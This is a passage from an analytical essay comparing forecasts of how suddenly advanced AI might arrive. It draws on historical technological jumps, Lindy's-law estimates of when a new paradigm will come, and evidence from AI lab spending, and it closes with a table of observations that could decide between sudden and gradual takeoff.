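| A sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
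| Such a jump at any time before extremely capable superintelligence | 20% |
| Language models are the main route to general AI or fully automated AI research, if general AI arrives before 2035 | 65% |
| Developers reach superintelligence basically by scaling language models | 30% |

The 3% is also conditional on other groups not deliberately holding back. It applies to a much more extreme event than Byrnes's full forecast, which allows up to two years instead of two weeks. Greenblatt expects a takeoff to take roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, so their time ranges overlap. They disagree much more about whether a small group could do it and how useful AI would be beforehand.

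He also allows that he could be wrong if language models start to gain more from added compute. They currently gain about one standard deviation of human performance for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and he can easily imagine this rising to between four and six. Going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level, about 5.5 standard deviations in his Go example, takes about 300,000 times more compute at the current rate, but only 8 to 24 times more at the higher rates. The takeoff could then last months or even weeks without any new paradigm.

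Greenblatt thinks recent history is mild evidence against a sudden takeoff. People who expect a gradual takeoff predicted that weaker AI would attract massive investment, and it has, whereas the sudden scenario implied almost nothing about investment. He thinks this should shift the odds by about two to one, which would lower a 50% belief in a sudden takeoff to 33%, but a 90% belief only to 82%. That seems fair, because Byrnes's forecast concerns a different kind of AI, and investment in language models isn't strong evidence about how that kind will develop.

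### How often technologies jump

Past technologies give some idea of how common sudden jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a study of 38 technological trends by the research group AI Impacts. The group found ten jumps that each brought at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate and were clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. The most striking example is nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

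The study's results can support quite different odds, depending on the question. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends, so 14% is the better starting point for estimating the chance that one particular advance will arrive in a jump.

Both figures are probably too high for a technology chosen at random, because the researchers mostly studied cases already suggested as possible jumps. About a third of their trends had at least one large and robust jump. Another survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, put the share nearer 4 technologies in 50, and says even this is probably too high. The count also depends heavily on judgement. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* attributes 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress to 63 events, but classes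 only ten of those events as large and robust.

Other results support Christiano's view that progress is smoother where many people are working hard on exactly the thing being measured, as they are in AI. Jumps were much more common in features that were not the main point of a product. Counting less certain jumps, the 16 such trends, which include the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The two AI trends in the study were also fairly smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. In image recognition, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was very short.

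The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a better precedent for Byrnes's forecast. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster year by year, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. The speed of the fastest crossing jumped, even though aeroplanes had improved steadily, because they couldn't compete with liners until they had enough range. Byrnes expects brain-like learning to improve unnoticed in the same way until it can do something that language models can't.

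Aeroplanes also show a weakness in his account, since they were useful for other things before they could cross the Atlantic, and anybody following their speed and range could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles. They needed a minimum speed to travel that far, so they were bound to break the speed record for delivering weapons, and somebody watching rockets improve could have predicted it. If a brain-like method has measurable abilities during its obscure stage, the jump should not surprise people who track those abilities.

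The definition of a large jump, a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, also fits AI badly. AI efficiency has been growing several-fold a year, so a hundred years at that rate is an enormous amount of progress, far more than in a field that had been improving slowly. Byrnes's scenario might therefore change the world without counting as a large jump.

### Whether a new paradigm is needed

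Others question how much depends on the next paradigm at all. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is aimed at people who think that general AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. It estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years so far will probably last about as long again. In the version that matches the post's numbers, the chance that the next change comes within t years is

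chance = t / (T + t)

The post applies this to the transformer and to modern deep learning, which it dates to 2010. The last row below extends it to the learning rule, which an essay on the levels of learning described as basically unchanged since 1986:

| Last change of this depth | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
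| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Learning rule | 40 | 13 years | 40 years | 120 years |

On this reasoning, even someone who thinks general AI needs a change as deep as the transformer or deep learning should allow a 25% chance that the change comes within three to five years. The post says that growing numbers of researchers will probably make it come sooner. But the formula uses only one number, and the result depends mostly on which past event is chosen. For the kind of change Byrnes has in mind, the last row is arguably the right one, and there the chance reaches 25% only after 13 years. The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years.

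The post then argues that developers could put a new method to use quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. As long as language models keep improving with scale, the large laboratories have no reason to risk switching. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and progress will resume where it left off.

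The quick spread of reasoning models suggests that this is plausible for some changes to the training signal. A few months looks too short for a deeper change, since even linear attention took about five years to reach large commercial models. The argument also assumes that the right proposal will already be available when scaling stops, which isn't guaranteed.

Some researchers expect the present paradigm to fall short. According to the post, Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks, thinks the first general AI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The change Byrnes describes is at least as fundamental as either of these.

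Dwarkesh Patel has a similar doubt, based on how companies spend money. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that laboratories pay for training environments in which models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. This would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, so he takes the spending as a reason for caution about the near future, though he expects explosive progress later. The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can recover the price of a training environment within a year or two and might well buy one even if it expected a better learner in five years.

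One of Byrnes's commenters argues that there is no better algorithm left to find. Several alternatives to the transformer now match it but don't clearly beat it, which suggests to the commenter that they all share some limit and that most gains come from scale. Beck and colleagues and Merrill and colleagues measured nearly parallel scaling lines, which fit this observation. But all of those models learn by backpropagation from the same kind of text. As another reader replies, their shared limit may come from that approach, and a different one might not have it.

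Other readers accept that language models will fall short and conclude that general AI is further away. One of them argues that neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's central algorithm, so a disappointment with language models would be a reason to relax. Greenblatt disagrees, partly because researchers can now afford training runs that use about as much computation as a human lifetime. He puts the chance of general AI within a decade at about 20% even if the current wave of progress ends. Byrnes points out that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and that even 25 years would be a normal planning period for infrastructure or a pension.

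### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Byrnes and his critics agree on many of the facts and differ on a handful of premises:

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will fall short of general AI | Laboratories add compute and training tasks, but models stop getting better at long, unfamiliar projects | A language model founds and runs a large company without human help |
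| A fairly simple algorithm explains the brain's abilities | One short program, with the same settings, learns vision, movement and language | Each ability turns out to need its own separate mechanism |
| An unfinished version is of little use | Removing any major part of a working system leaves it worse than a language model | Companies earn a lot from partial versions, or from adding single parts to language models |
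| Imitating people doesn't help a brain-like learner | Training on human text slows it down or lowers its final level | The best early versions all start from human text |
| Nothing slow stands between impressive results and superintelligence | The first impressive system already needs about as little compute as later ones | The first system needs 1,000 times more, and the requirement falls only a few-fold each year |
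| Researchers do the efficiency work early | Small groups publish fast, parallel versions of methods that few people use | A promising method exists only as slow research code, and a large laboratory needs a year to rebuild it |

The premise about early efficiency work is the easiest to check now, and current evidence mostly contradicts it. New methods have usually received fast kernels and distributed software after a well-funded organization took an interest. Moonshot developed the distributed version of Muon, and linear attention still needed new caching software when it was used in Kimi K3. Small groups with toy models have little reason to write such software, although AI agents may make it easy enough that they do so anyway.

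The premises about unfinished versions, imitation and slow bottlenecks are much harder to test in advance, because testing each one requires a brain-like system that already works reasonably well. Christiano's forecast will be confirmed if world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, but it can't be refuted until a sudden takeoff has happened. If Byrnes is right about the two years, researchers would have at most that long to make the most informative observations, and they might not know at first that the period had begun.
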